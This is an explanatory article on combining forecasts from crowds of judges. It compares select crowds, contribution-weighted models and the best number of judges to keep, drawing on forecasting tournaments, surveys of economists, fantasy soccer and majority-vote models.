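Mannes and colleagues suspected that students picked pairs because they were unsure who would be best, rather than because they understood averaging. They tested the idea on 201 adults with a new film committee, whose members had missed by an average of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 people over their last 30 films. Participants could choose as many members as they liked, and the committee would average those members' forecasts. Forty-four chose one member, 82 chose two, 59 chose three, five chose four and 11 chose all five.

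The participants' beliefs fitted the hedging explanation. Those who thought individual performance was hard to predict were more likely to choose a select crowd over the best member, while those who thought averaging was accurate were more likely to choose the whole committee instead. These beliefs explained only a small part of the variation in people's choices, so other motives probably mattered too.

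These choices were not necessarily mistakes, because the participants had no information about error correlation. If the five members' errors are independent, unbiased and bell-shaped, the average of the best two members, a popular choice, misses by about 16.0 people, compared with 13.8 for the whole committee. If the errors of every pair of members have a correlation of 0.5, the best two miss by 19.5 and the whole committee by 23.3, which is worse than the best member alone.

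Mannes and colleagues think that people can often pick out the better members of a group, but not the very best one. Confidence, talkativeness and having more information all mislead people about who is most expert. With a select crowd, mistaking the third-best judge for the best doesn't matter if both are included. In *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2024), an updated book chapter, Larrick, Mannes and Soll return to people's attraction to single experts and conclude that people often learn too little from others.

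### Is the strategy robust?

The 2012 results support the view that relying on one expert is risky. Across the 40 laboratory data sets, the best member's score had a standard deviation of 0.24 with both cumulative and recent records. The standard deviation for select crowds was 0.14 with cumulative records and 0.16 with recent ones.

They offer less support for the claim that the whole-crowd average is fragile, since its standard deviation was only 0.13. In the economic data it was 0.03, as low as any select crowd's. The whole-crowd average would be a poor choice for a crowd whose skill varied as widely as the first film committee's, but none of the averages in the 2012 test suggests that such crowds were common.

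These standard deviations describe differences between data sets. Mannes and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy varied from one round to the next. They expected a select crowd to be steadier than the best member but less steady than the whole-crowd average, and left the question for further research. They also noted that collecting and scoring past answers costs money and is unnecessary when averaging everyone.

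#### When the records are useless

The main danger is a ranking that reflects only luck. Suppose 40 judges are equally skilled, so the top five are in effect chosen at random. If the judges' errors are independent, the typical error of the five judges' average is 2.8 times that of all 40. It is about 8 percent larger if every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.5, and about 2 percent larger if the correlation is 0.8. A useless ranking therefore does little harm among economists, who tend to make the same errors, but can do a lot of harm when judges err independently.

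Soll uses a classroom example, reported by the Fuqua School of Business, to show how a select crowd can be less accurate than the whole crowd. Students guess the dollar value of the nickels that would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The answer is $69. A randomly chosen student misses by $45 on average, the average of two students' guesses misses by $35, and the average of three misses by $30. Going from 10 students to 50 cuts the error by another $10, as much as going from one to two. Five students chosen on meaningless records would therefore miss by at least $10 more than all 50 would. Soll recommends select crowds for pools of 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people who have been ranked by past accuracy.

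DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments would affect people's effort on a task. None of the study's measures of expertise improved accuracy, and full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. According to a summary in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, the average error was 169 for a single expert, 114 for the average of five and 99 for the average of twenty. Choosing five experts by academic rank would thus have produced about 15 percent more error than using twenty, though far less than relying on one. Past accuracy was a better guide than status. Non-experts who did well on the first half of the forecasts matched the experts on the second half.

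#### Has anyone repeated the test?

Duke University's *Publications of Richard P. Larrick*, which runs to November 2026, shows no obvious repeat of the 90-data-set study. Independent researchers have tested related rules. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) ranked forecasters by comparing their answers with one another's. Across 14 forecasting data sets, it found that accuracy usually peaked when only the top 5 to 20 percent remained. That supports small crowds in general, but the best crowd size can be identified only after the results are in, and the ranking does not use track records.

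The closest independent check is by Olsson and Loveday, who ranked economists in US and euro-area surveys by their accuracy over the previous four quarters. The select crowds had 16 percent less squared error than the whole-crowd average and beat it in 87 percent of 30 trials. These crowds usually had only two or three members because the researchers chose whichever size had worked best in the ranking period. They did not test a fixed crowd of five, and suggested that others test how well that rule generalises to new data.

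## Is the least accurate judge the right one to drop?

The least accurate judge is not always the right one to drop, because a judge with a poor record can still improve an average by making different errors from everyone else's. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen therefore proposed dropping the judges whose removal would have made the crowd more accurate, whatever their own records.

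### The contribution score, step by step

Budescu and Chen call their method the contribution-weighted model. It starts from past questions with known answers and has five steps:

1. Average everyone's forecasts of a past event and score the average.
2. Take one judge out, average the remaining forecasts and score the new average. The judge's contribution on that event is the amount by which the crowd did better with the judge than without.
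3. Average these differences over all the events the judge answered, which gives the judge's contribution score. Repeat for every judge.
4. Drop every judge whose contribution score is zero or lower.
5. Weight the remaining judges in proportion to their contribution scores, and use the weighted average as the forecast of the next event.

Suppose three judges have forecast two events, of which only event 1 happened.

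| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | All three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of event 1 (happened) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Forecast of event 2 (did not happen) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Own Brier score | 0.325 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.247 |
| Brier score of the other two, averaged | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.331 | |
| Contribution score | +0.003 | −0.021 | +0.084 | |

B and C have the same Brier score, so they tie in a ranking by track record. But dropping B improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.226, while dropping C worsens it to 0.331. C was badly wrong about event 1, when A and B were right, but was the only one to doubt event 2. A has the best record but adds almost nothing to the crowd, because B's forecasts are nearly the same.

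A judge's contribution score is positive exactly when the judge's past answers pass the earlier test for adding a member to a group. B and C have the same mean squared error, but B's errors are more similar to those of the other two judges. The mean product of a judge's error and the others' average error is 0.245 for B and 0.14 for C.

The method's last step, weighting the remaining judges by their contribution scores, works badly in this tiny crowd. It gives C 97 percent of the weight and A 3 percent, and the weighted average has a Brier score of 0.326 on the same two events. That is worse than both the plain average of all three judges and the plain average of A and C, which scores 0.226. Here the contribution scores show which judge to drop, but they are a poor guide to how much weight to give the others.

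### What earns a judge credit

In a large crowd of *n* judges, a judge's contribution on one question is approximately

2 × crowd's error × (crowd's error − judge's error) / (*n* − 1)

A judge therefore earns credit by differing from the crowd in the direction of the truth, and earns the most when the crowd is badly wrong. Questions that the crowd gets nearly right hardly count. Budescu and Chen see this as the method's main advantage. Judges tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so their own scores often reflect which questions they answered. The contribution score instead compares them only with the crowd.

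If everyone answers every question, the formula's contribution scores add up to almost zero, because the judges' distances above and below the crowd's average cancel. Some judges must therefore fall below the cut-off even if all are equally skilled. The rule tends to drop about half of any large crowd, however good or bad its members are.

The other problem is that each score measures the effect of removing one judge while everyone else stays, but the method removes all the low scorers at once. Suppose 60 judges always guess 10 too high and 40 always guess 10 too low, so the crowd's average is 2 too high. Each of the 60 has a negative contribution score, and each of the 40 has a positive one. Dropping all 60 leaves an average that is 10 too low, five times as far from the truth. Dropping only 20 of them would make the average exactly right. A judge who was exactly right would also score only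 about a sixth as much as one who guessed 10 too low.

Real crowds are rarely so neatly divided, and the practical question is whether contribution scores from past events improve forecasts of new ones.

### A test on current events

The data came from Forecasting ACE, a public website that opened in July 2010. ACE, short for Aggregative Contingent Estimation, was a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme is best known for its forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, by Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, five university-based teams submitted a forecast for every question each day, using whatever methods they liked, and IARPA asked more than 500 questions in four years.

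By January 2012, 1,233 volunteers had given probabilities for 104 yes-or-no events on the website, in fields such as politics, business and military affairs. They chose which events to forecast, and their only reward was a place on a leaderboard. Budescu and Chen analysed the 420 who had answered at least ten questions, because shorter records depend mostly on luck. These volunteers had answered 23 questions on average, and only 37 percent had any forecasting experience.

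To test the method, Budescu and Chen left out one event, calculated everyone's contribution score from the other events, forecast the omitted event, and repeated this for each event. They converted Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and a forecast of 50 percent always earns 75.

| How the forecasts were combined | Judges used | Average score | Change in remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
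| Contribution weights | About 220 | 88.26 | −28% |
| Plain average of positive contributors | About 220 | 86.46 | −17% |
| Plain average of those with ten or more answers | 420 | 83.73 | Benchmark |
| Plain average of all volunteers | 1,233 | 83.62 | +1% |
| Weights from own accuracy, best judges only | 220 | 80.07 | +22% |
| Weights from own accuracy | 420 | 77.35 | +39% |

The last column shows the change in the distance from a perfect score of 100. Contribution weights cut that distance from 16.27 points to 11.74. Dropping the judges with negative scores accounted for 60 percent of the gain, and unequal weights accounted for the other 40 percent.

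Weighting judges by their accuracy did worse overall than the plain average. On the median event, accuracy weights for the best 220 judges scored 89.16, higher than the plain average's 87.45, but they did worse overall because they scored very low on a few events. Their worst score was 9.46, compared with 41.58 for the plain average. Neither version of accuracy weighting was a select crowd of the kind that Mannes and colleagues recommend, since both used unequal weights and at least 220 people.

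The size of the gain also depends on the scoring rule. When Budescu and Chen repeated the analysis with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, contribution weights cut the remaining error by only 7 percent.

### Does leaving out one event flatter the method?

The test may make the method look better than it is, because the weights for an event early in the data came partly from events that ended months later. No real forecaster could have used those results. If two events depended on the same news, such as two questions about one government's survival, a judge who was right about one would probably be right about the other, so scoring judges on one would give the method an unfair advantage in predicting the other.

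There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Cooke (2013) explains it in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* with two experts who forecast coin tosses. One always gives heads an 80 percent chance, and the other always gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, their records are equally good, so weighting them by their records gives a combined forecast of 50 percent. If one tail is left out to test the weights, the expert who favours heads looks four times as credible, and the forecast for the missing tail becomes 68 percent heads. Leaving out a head produces the same mistake in reverse. The weights therefore look worse than equal weights on every toss left out, although they would do equally well on new tosses.

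Cooke has a stake in the matter because he invented a rival way of weighting experts by their records, but his argument applies to contribution scores too. When a tester leaves out an event, the judges who got it wrong gain weight because their worst answer is no longer counted. The three-judge example is an extreme case. When the judges are scored on event 1 alone, A and B get positive scores and C a negative one, so the method forecasts event 2 at 0.8, and it does not happen. When they are scored on event 2 alone, the method keeps only C, who forecast event 1 at 0.2, and it happens. The Brier score is 0.64 both times, against 0.247 for the plain average. Leaving out one event matters much less when each judge has 23 answers.

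Two further tests suggest that neither bias was large. *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, an earlier working paper by Budescu and Chen, replaced the real forecasts with random ones that had the same average and spread on each event, so that no simulated judge was consistently better than another. Contribution weights then scored 81.18 and the plain average 81.42. If the testing procedure had created false gains, they should have appeared here. However, the random judges had no knowledge that carried over between related events, so this test could not detect that kind of leak.

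In the other test, Budescu and Chen took 90 new events, posted between January and April 2012, and forecast each using contribution scores from the original 104 events and the new ones already resolved. Contribution weights beat the plain average on 71 of the 90. The average score rose from 83.56 to 87.90, a gain of 26 percent of the remaining error, calculated in the same way as the 28 percent above. The method therefore did about as well on new events as it had when leaving out one event at a time. The published improvement is 39 percent, more than in the first test, but that figure is probably an average of the percentage gains on individual events.

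The method's effect varied by subject. It raised the score by about seven points for military and political events but barely changed it for business. In economics it lowered the score from 83.73 to 78.59, though that result comes from only 16 events, with about 37 forecasters each, of whom an average of ten had positive contribution scores.

### European inflation and growth

The website's volunteers chose their own questions, and few were experts in every subject. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a second study on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists answer the same questions at the same time. The economists estimated the probability that inflation and growth about nine months ahead would fall within various ranges, which the researchers grouped into seven. Budescu and Chen analysed 90 forecasters from 1999 to 2011 and updated the contribution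 scores once a year.

For inflation, the plain average scored 57.86, barely above the 57.15 for a uniform guess that treats all seven ranges as equally likely. Contribution weights raised the score to 60.97, cutting the remaining error by 7 percent, and a plain average of only the positive contributors scored 60.31. For growth, the plain average scored 53.39 and contribution weights scored 54.48, both worse than the uniform guess. The economists were too confident in the wrong ranges, and reweighting could not correct this because none of them had the necessary knowledge.

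Budescu and Chen also tried keeping only the top contributors on inflation. The score peaked at 62.57 with a plain average of the best six, which left about 11 percent less error than averaging the whole crowd. With fewer than three, the method did worse than averaging everyone. But they found the number six by trying every size on the same data, so the peak benefits from hindsight. The comparison of weights is less open to that objection, because equal weights beat contribution weights at every size below 16 that Budescu and Chen plotted, as in the three-judge example.

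The inflation forecasts also show how often judges' accuracy and contribution conflict. Budescu and Chen sorted the 76 economists with at least ten forecasts by whether they beat the uniform guess and whether their average contribution was positive.

| | Positive contribution | Negative contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the uniform guess | 20 | 2 |
| Did worse than the uniform guess | 15 | 39 |

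Judging by accuracy and judging by contribution led to the same result for 59 of the 76 economists. Another 15 did worse than a uniform guess but still improved the crowd. Their average score was 51.0, compared with 60.8 for the 20 who beat a uniform guess and improved the crowd. Some did badly early on and well later, or the reverse, and Budescu and Chen suggest that they relied on clues that were informative only at certain times. In a master's thesis, Heisig likewise found that the contribution method selects judges only partly for their individual expertise.

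The economists' skill at forecasting inflation was a weak guide to their skill at forecasting growth. Of these economists, 41 percent had a positive contribution for one but not the other. If the two had been unrelated, about half would have. Someone choosing judges for a new question should therefore use records on the same kind of question where they exist.

Even this test may have used some results too early. At the start of a year, the outcomes of most forecasts from the previous year's surveys were still unknown, because the economists were predicting nine months ahead. If the researchers scored all four of those surveys before forecasting the new year, as their description suggests, the weights relied on outcomes that a real user would not yet have known.

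Huang and colleagues used the same survey to estimate how many past forecasts per person are needed before contribution weights can be trusted over the plain average. They studied nine forecasters of inflation and eight of unemployment. Fewer than 32 past forecasts per person were enough for inflation, but unemployment needed at least 40. The survey is quarterly, so 40 forecasts of one kind take ten years to collect. They reached these totals by pooling forecasts made one and two years ahead. They also split the forecasts into training and test sets at random, so a forecaster's record could include answers about the same year as the test question, and the estimates are probably optimistic as a result.

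### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test, *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016), applied contribution weights to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament. The project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was so far ahead after two years that it was the only one of the five teams to continue. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and trained some of them in probability. Slides by Chen and colleagues give an earlier version of the results, for people who had answered at least 20 questions.

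| Season and group | Plain average | Weights from own accuracy | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, alone, untrained | 87.98 | 90.69 | 94.08 |
| 2012–13, alone, trained | 90.61 | 92.84 | 96.64 |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 90.77 | 93.40 | 95.20 |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 93.12 | 95.20 | 97.23 |
| 2013–14, alone, untrained | 89.82 | 91.83 | 93.67 |
| 2013–14, alone, trained | 90.67 | 92.38 | 93.33 |
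| 2013–14, teams without a coach | 95.30 | 95.67 | 95.77 |
| 2013–14, teams with a coach | 95.13 | 95.09 | 95.67 |

Contribution weights were the most accurate in all eight groups. In the first season they cut the plain average's remaining error by between 48 and 64 percent. In the second season they cut it by 38 percent for untrained people working alone but by only 10 or 11 percent for the teams. Team members shared information, and their plain average was already above 95, which left less to gain by choosing among them.

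The middle column matters for select crowds because weighting people by their own accuracy beat a plain average in seven of the eight groups. On the ACE website, the same approach had done much worse than a plain average. It may have failed there because members of that crowd answered fewer questions, or because of how the researchers built the weights. The advantage of contribution scores over ordinary track records is therefore probably smaller than it appeared in the first study. In the second season's teams without a coach, it was a tenth of a point.

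The researchers also tested whether the method saves money, measuring cost by the number of answers collected. In the second season, 105 trained people worked alone, and there were 86 questions, which makes 9,030 answers if everyone answered everything. If all 105 answered 25 practice questions and only the 20 with the highest contribution scores answered the other 61, the total would be 3,845, a saving of 57 percent. On the 36 test questions, these 20 people scored 95.29, with 27 percent less remaining error than weights based on accuracy. With 15 people chosen at random and 40 practice questions, the saving was 46 percent and the score was 93.97.

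Most of the remaining cost comes from the practice questions, which everyone has to answer before anyone knows whom to drop. A project that asks only a few dozen questions would save little by dropping judges.

In another analysis, Chen and colleagues added simulated forecasters who lied, and they report that the method still performed strongly. Anyone whose false forecasts repeatedly make the crowd less accurate gets a negative contribution score and drops out. This protection works only after the false forecasts have been scored, so it would not stop someone who builds a good record honestly and then starts lying.

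### Football, where good judges are hard to find

Budescu and Chen's working paper includes a test that is not in the published article. It used 93 fans who had predicted the results of American football games every week during the 2007 season. The fans predicted poorly, and weighting them by contribution made the combined forecast about 2 percent worse than the plain average.

Budescu and Chen then created simulated experts by copying fans' predictions and capping every error at 15 points. In groups of 62 fans and 31 simulated experts, the method identified all 31 by the third week, and contribution weights cut the remaining error by 15 percent, compared with 4 percent in a group of only simulated experts. The simulation used the results of the games, so it cannot show that such experts exist, but it does show that contribution weights help most when a few judges are much better than the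 rest, as the spread of skill would suggest.

Independent researchers also used sport to compare a select crowd of five with other ways of combining forecasts. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2020) describes an online contest in which people gave probabilities for a win, a draw or a loss in each of the tournament's 64 matches. Of the 511 registered participants, 57 forecast every match. The researchers scored each way of combining the forecasts as if it were another contestant, choosing and weighting judges only by their results in earlier matches.

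| Way of combining forecasts | Average score per match | Rank among 71 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 71.9 | 6 |
| Plain average | 71.4 | 12.5 |
| Average of the top 20 so far | 71.1 | 17 |
| Average of the top 10 so far | 71.1 | 18.5 |
| Average of the top 5 so far | 70.7 | 23 |
| Leader so far | 69.3 | 40 |

The smaller the select crowd, the worse it did. Still, the differences were small compared with the 66.7 scored by assigning a one-third chance to each outcome, and one tournament is weak evidence. Inácio and colleagues checked by simulating 100,000 tournaments that treated the forecasts of the contest's winner, a statistical model, as the true probabilities. The plain average finished 10th on average, contribution weights 14th and the top five 15th. The top five's finishing position also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 7.7 places, about twice that of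 the plain average. The top five came first in 1.2 percent of the simulations, against 0.2 percent for each of the others.

On this evidence, contribution weights placed sixth in the real contest partly by luck, and someone who had to choose before the tournament should have averaged everyone's forecasts. Sixty-four matches were too few to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Even though the simulations treated the winning model's probabilities as correct, it came first in only 28 percent of them, and it would have needed about 576 matches to win 95 percent of the time. In simulations of longer contests, contribution weights improved more than any other entry, but the advantage took hundreds of matches to show.

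### Removing judges one at a time

The example of 60 high and 40 low guessers suggests recalculating the effect of removing each remaining judge after every removal. Olsson and Loveday tried this on the US and euro-area surveys of economists. Starting with the whole crowd, they repeatedly removed the economist whose departure would most reduce the group's past squared error, until no removal would reduce it further. The table compares the resulting groups with other selections in 30 tests. A ratio below 1 means less squared error than the whole-crowd average.

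| Selection method | Average group size | Average error ratio | Tests in which it beat the whole crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time, recalculating each time | 10.3 | 0.74 | 90% |
| Positive contributors, cut to the best size, equal weights | 8.1 | 0.78 | 90% |
| Best records over four quarters, equal weights | 2.6 | 0.84 | 87% |
| All positive contributors, equal weights | 20.3 | 0.89 | 90% |
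| All positive contributors, contribution weights | 20.3 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Positive contributors, cut to the best size, contribution weights | 7.9 | 1.22 | 80% |

Equal weights did better than contribution weights for both kinds of group. Contribution weights were also much less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.62 across tests when applied to all positive contributors, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. Olsson and Loveday attribute this to calculating the scores from only one quarter's forecasts, which makes the sizes of the contributions unreliable even where their signs are useful. When the scores used all past forecasts, contribution weights did better than equal weights on euro-area inflation, as Budescu and Chen had found.

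Recalculating after each removal appears to help, but the timing of the tests casts doubt on all these gains. The training quarters came immediately before the quarter being forecast, and 24 of the 30 tests used forecasts for a whole calendar year. Nobody could score a forecast made in late 2000 for the year 2001 until 2002, yet the first test quarter was early 2001. Consecutive surveys also often ask about the same year, so an economist who was accurate in one would usually be accurate in the next. If Olsson and Loveday scored the forecasts as they describe, they selected economists using results that were not yet available. This might explain why the latest quarter alone was the best guide for most of their methods, and it would also inflate the 16 percent gain they found for ordinary track records.

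## How many judges should be kept?

Mannes and colleagues recommend keeping five judges, and Budescu and Chen's inflation forecasts were most accurate with six. Neither study could show what happens when thousands of ranked judges are available. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri used an online soccer game to test groups of every size from one person to 61,635.

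### The fantasy-soccer study

In the Fantasy Premier League, each participant, called a manager, picks a team of English Premier League players and earns points when those players do well in real matches. Every week the manager also names one player as captain, whose points count double. Goldstein and colleagues treated this choice as a vote for the player who would do best that week. They collected the 2012–13 scores of about 2.5 million managers and the full weekly teams of 100,000 of them, chosen at random.

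Of those 100,000, 38,365 were playing for the first time and had no record, which left 61,635 to rank. Using data from seasons before 2012–13, the researchers fitted a simple model that predicted a manager's 2011–12 score from the number of seasons they had played before and their average percentile rank in those seasons. They fitted it without the 61,635, so neither the managers under test nor the 2012–13 results affected it. The model explained 21 percent of the variation in scores, so the ranking was informative but noisy. It ranked managers on their total scores because the game does not publish past captain choices.

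For every *k*, Goldstein and colleagues took the top *k* managers, found their most popular captain each week, and added up the points those captains earned over the 38-week season.

| Whose captain choice | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One manager chosen at random | 212 |
| One random manager from the top 10,000 | 245 |
| One random manager from the top 100 | 277 |
| One random manager from the top 10 | 302 |
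| Most popular choice of all 61,635 | About 280 |
| Most popular choice of the top *k*, for every *k* up to 10,000 | More than 300 |

Most of the gain came from voting, which added 68 points to a random manager's score, and 30 random managers were enough to achieve it. Discarding the lower-ranked five-sixths of the crowd added at least 20 more points. The top groups' votes outscored 93 percent of the top 10,000 managers, from whom the voters were drawn. Small groups gave erratic results because a single vote could change the captain. Larger groups were steadier, but their scores declined slowly as weaker managers joined. Two formulas that gave better-ranked managers more votes made little difference.

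The study covers one season, and a 20-point advantage amounts to five goals by strikers, at four points each. The groups also overlap, since the top 5,000 contains the top 4,000, so the success of 10,000 different group sizes is much closer to one result than to 10,000 independent ones. Managers could only captain players they owned, so the better managers' votes may partly reflect better teams rather than better judgement about captains.

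A follow-up by other researchers supports the same conclusion. In *Who Should Be the Captain This Week?*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2019) ranked 2,786 managers by their results in earlier seasons and studied them over 25 weeks of the 2015–16 season. Crowds of six scored highest when drawn from the top 2 percent, about 56 managers, and scored lower when drawn from the top 10 or 20 percent.

### Why a majority can be most accurate with 61 judges

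Goldstein and colleagues explain the decline with a model of a vote between two players, one of whom is better. The *m*-th best judge picks the better player with probability

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98^(*m* − 1)

The best judge is right 80 percent of the time, the 60th 59 percent and the 100th about 54 percent. Nobody is worse than a coin toss. The judges vote independently, and the majority's choice wins. Working through the formula gives these accuracies:

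| Top judges voting | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 11 | 98% |
| 31 | 99.6% |
| 61 | 99.8% |
| 101 | 99.6% |
| 501 | 91% |
| 1,001 | 83% |
| 10,001 | 62% |

Each judge's edge, the amount by which their accuracy exceeds 50 percent, adds to the expected number of right votes. The 61 best judges should produce about 10.6 more right votes than half, while chance typically moves the count by 3.6. Later judges have almost no edge, so the expected surplus over half can never exceed 15 votes, however many join. But the variation due to chance grows with the square root of the group's size, and with 10,001 judges it is typically 50 votes. Beyond about 1,300 judges, the majority is less accurate than the best judge alone.

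Goldstein and colleagues found the peak of 61 by simulating votes. An exact calculation puts it at 57, but the curve is so flat there that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

They also derived a rule for when adding a judge to a group of *k* helps. If all votes are about equally variable, the newcomer's edge must be at least √(*k*² + *k*) − *k* times the group's average edge, which is close to one half for all but the smallest groups. For example, if three or more judges are right 70 percent of the time on average, adding one who is right 60 percent of the time improves the vote, but adding one who is right 59 percent of the time does not.

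The peak depends heavily on the assumption that the judges' edge shrinks towards zero. If the weakest judges were right 55 percent of the time instead of 50, a majority of 1,000 would be more accurate than a majority of 61, and a large enough crowd would be almost certain to be right. The fantasy game looks more like this case. Its whole crowd still scored 280 points, far more than a typical manager, whereas the model's majority has lost most of its accuracy by 10,000 voters. The model also assumes that we know the judges' true order of skill and that their mistakes are independent.

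Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, made the same two assumptions, but in their main case people's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The best voters form a congress that decides by majority. They proved that the most accurate congress contains between about 17 and 50 percent of the population, and their simulations suggest about a quarter. The best number of judges grows in proportion to the crowd because a larger population contains more excellent judges, whereas in the fantasy-soccer model it is the same for a crowd of a hundred or a million.

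### When a small random group beats a large one

So far, the reason for keeping fewer judges has been that the discarded ones are worse. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, showed that a small group deciding by majority vote can beat a larger one even if its members are chosen at random. Galesic's institution, the Santa Fe Institute, puts the best size at around five to seven.

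Their argument starts from an eighteenth-century result, the Condorcet jury theorem. If each independent voter is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more accurate. If each is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority more reliably wrong. Committees face both kinds of question, and cannot tell beforehand which kind is coming. A group's accuracy over many questions is therefore

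*e* × (accuracy on easy questions) + (1 − *e*) × (accuracy on hard questions)

where *e* is the share of easy questions. In Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, a set of lecture slides, individual election forecasts are right 88 percent of the time on easy questions and 34 percent on hard ones. Suppose that four questions in five are easy.

| Voters chosen at random | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
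|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 34.0% | 77.2% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 22.0% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 18.4% | 83.2% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 4.8% | 81.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Five voters are enough to get almost all the accuracy a group can gain on easy questions. Adding more voters mostly reduces the chance that the majority will be right by luck on a hard question. A moderate size works best when easy questions are more common than hard ones and people beat chance on the easy ones by more than they fall short of it on the hard ones. Galesic's figures for medical diagnosis, economic forecasting and general knowledge fit the second condition, with individuals right 81 to 86 percent of the time on easy questions and 38 to 43 percent on hard ones.

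In this example, the advantage over a very large group is modest, about three percentage points. It also applies only to votes, not to averages of numerical estimates, and it supports asking fewer people rather than discarding the worst ones.

*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) describes a related effect in a model of animals that decide together. Some members of a group rely on evidence that each sees separately, and others follow a cue that looks the same to everyone. Suppose that three-quarters use their own evidence, which is right 65 percent of the time, and the rest follow a shared cue that is right 70 percent of the time. When the cue is wrong, only 49 percent of the members are right on average, so a very large group is nearly always wrong. A group of 31 is right about 83 percent of the time and a group of 10,000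 only about 70 percent. A minority who share one source of information can thus decide the vote of a huge crowd, while a smaller group sometimes has a correct majority by chance even when the cue is wrong.

### What sets the best size

In the fantasy-soccer model, the best number of judges to keep depends almost entirely on how quickly skill falls with rank. If each judge's edge is *b* times that of the judge ranked just above, the best group has roughly 1.26/(−ln *b*) members. (The formula printed by Goldstein and colleagues omits a logarithm.) The best size is about 125 with *b* = 0.99, 62 with 0.98, and 12 with 0.9. A best size of five or six requires *b* = 0.8, which gives the fifth judge only about 40 percent of the best judge's edge. Keeping five independent voters therefore makes sense when skill falls quickly, but otherwise discards useful votes.

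The best number of judges to keep depends on how good the judge ranked *m*-th is on average, and a noisy ranking moves that average towards the crowd's mean at every position. Suppose the fantasy-soccer model's 100 best judges are the whole crowd. With a perfect ranking, keeping about 60 is best. If the ranking captures only half of the true differences in skill at every position, keeping all 100 is best. A short track record makes the ranking noisier, so it is a reason to keep more judges, though people who follow last season's winner do the opposite.

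Correlated errors usually reduce the best number of judges to keep, as in the earlier example of five judges, where it fell from five to two. If the judges are also similar in skill, as the economists were, the exact number matters little.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest another way correlation could make weaker judges redundant. In a second model, a better-informed manager sees their own information and a noisy version of a rival's. To maximize the chance of beating the rival, this manager usually gives the rival's information more weight than accuracy requires. The better manager's estimate then already includes too much of the weaker one's information, so the most accurate combination may give the weaker manager a negative weight. The model has only two managers, and the researchers did not test it on the captain choices.

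Answers also cost money, and the most accurate group can be far larger than the one worth paying for. If skill in a population of 1,000 is distributed as Revel and colleagues assume, a majority vote of the top three is wrong about once in 91,000 decisions. The most accurate congress would have around 250 members, but the other 247 could only reduce that already tiny error rate. Revel and colleagues mention an earlier model by Malik Magdon-Ismail and Lirong Xia in which the best congress is a fixed share of the population if the cost of representatives is ignored, but grows only with the logarithm of the population if it is included.

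Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019), in *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, measured this trade-off on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They paid workers five cents per answer on a 60-question intelligence test and, for each question, took the most common answer among 1 to 24 random workers. One answer per question gave an average IQ score. Six gave a score about 15 points higher and cost $15 more, and each further answer added less. In a subset of 50 workers who finished the whole test, the groups did about as well as their best member, whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

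Using a select crowd saves less work than its size suggests, because everyone has to answer the practice questions first. When the answers already exist, as in a published survey, keeping more judges takes no extra work, so accuracy alone should decide how many to keep.

### Fixing *k* before the results arrive

A measured curve of accuracy against group size has a highest point even if every size is equally good. Suppose ten group sizes each truly reduce error by 4 percent, but chance typically shifts each measured reduction by 5 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the size that looks best will appear to reduce error by nearly 12 percent on average. Groups that share members have related errors, which usually makes the exaggeration smaller but does not eliminate it.

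Goldstein and colleagues avoided most of the problem. They ranked the managers before the season, reported results for every crowd size and did not recommend the one that happened to score highest. Almost any *k* between 1 and 10,000, chosen in advance, would have beaten the whole crowd that season. But the limit of 10,000 was itself identified from the results, and the study does not show whether the top sixth of managers would be a good cut-off in another season or game.

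Choosing *k* on earlier questions and testing it on later ones can also work, but it needs a lot of data. Olsson and Loveday chose very small crowds this way, which may reflect their short record more than the panel. In the fantasy-soccer model, the accuracy of crowds of 31, 61 and 101 judges differs by only about 0.2 percentage points, too little to detect with a few dozen past questions. With a record that short, a round number chosen beforehand is safer than a tuned one, and the noise in the ranking is a reason to round up.

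## Does dropping forecasters work in surveys of economists?

Surveys of economists are a natural place to test select crowds because the same questions repeat every quarter, the results are public, and the records go back decades. But most economists stay on a panel for only a few years, and their errors are highly correlated. In some tests on these surveys, dropping forecasters cut the error of the average forecast by a few percent, while in others it increased the error.

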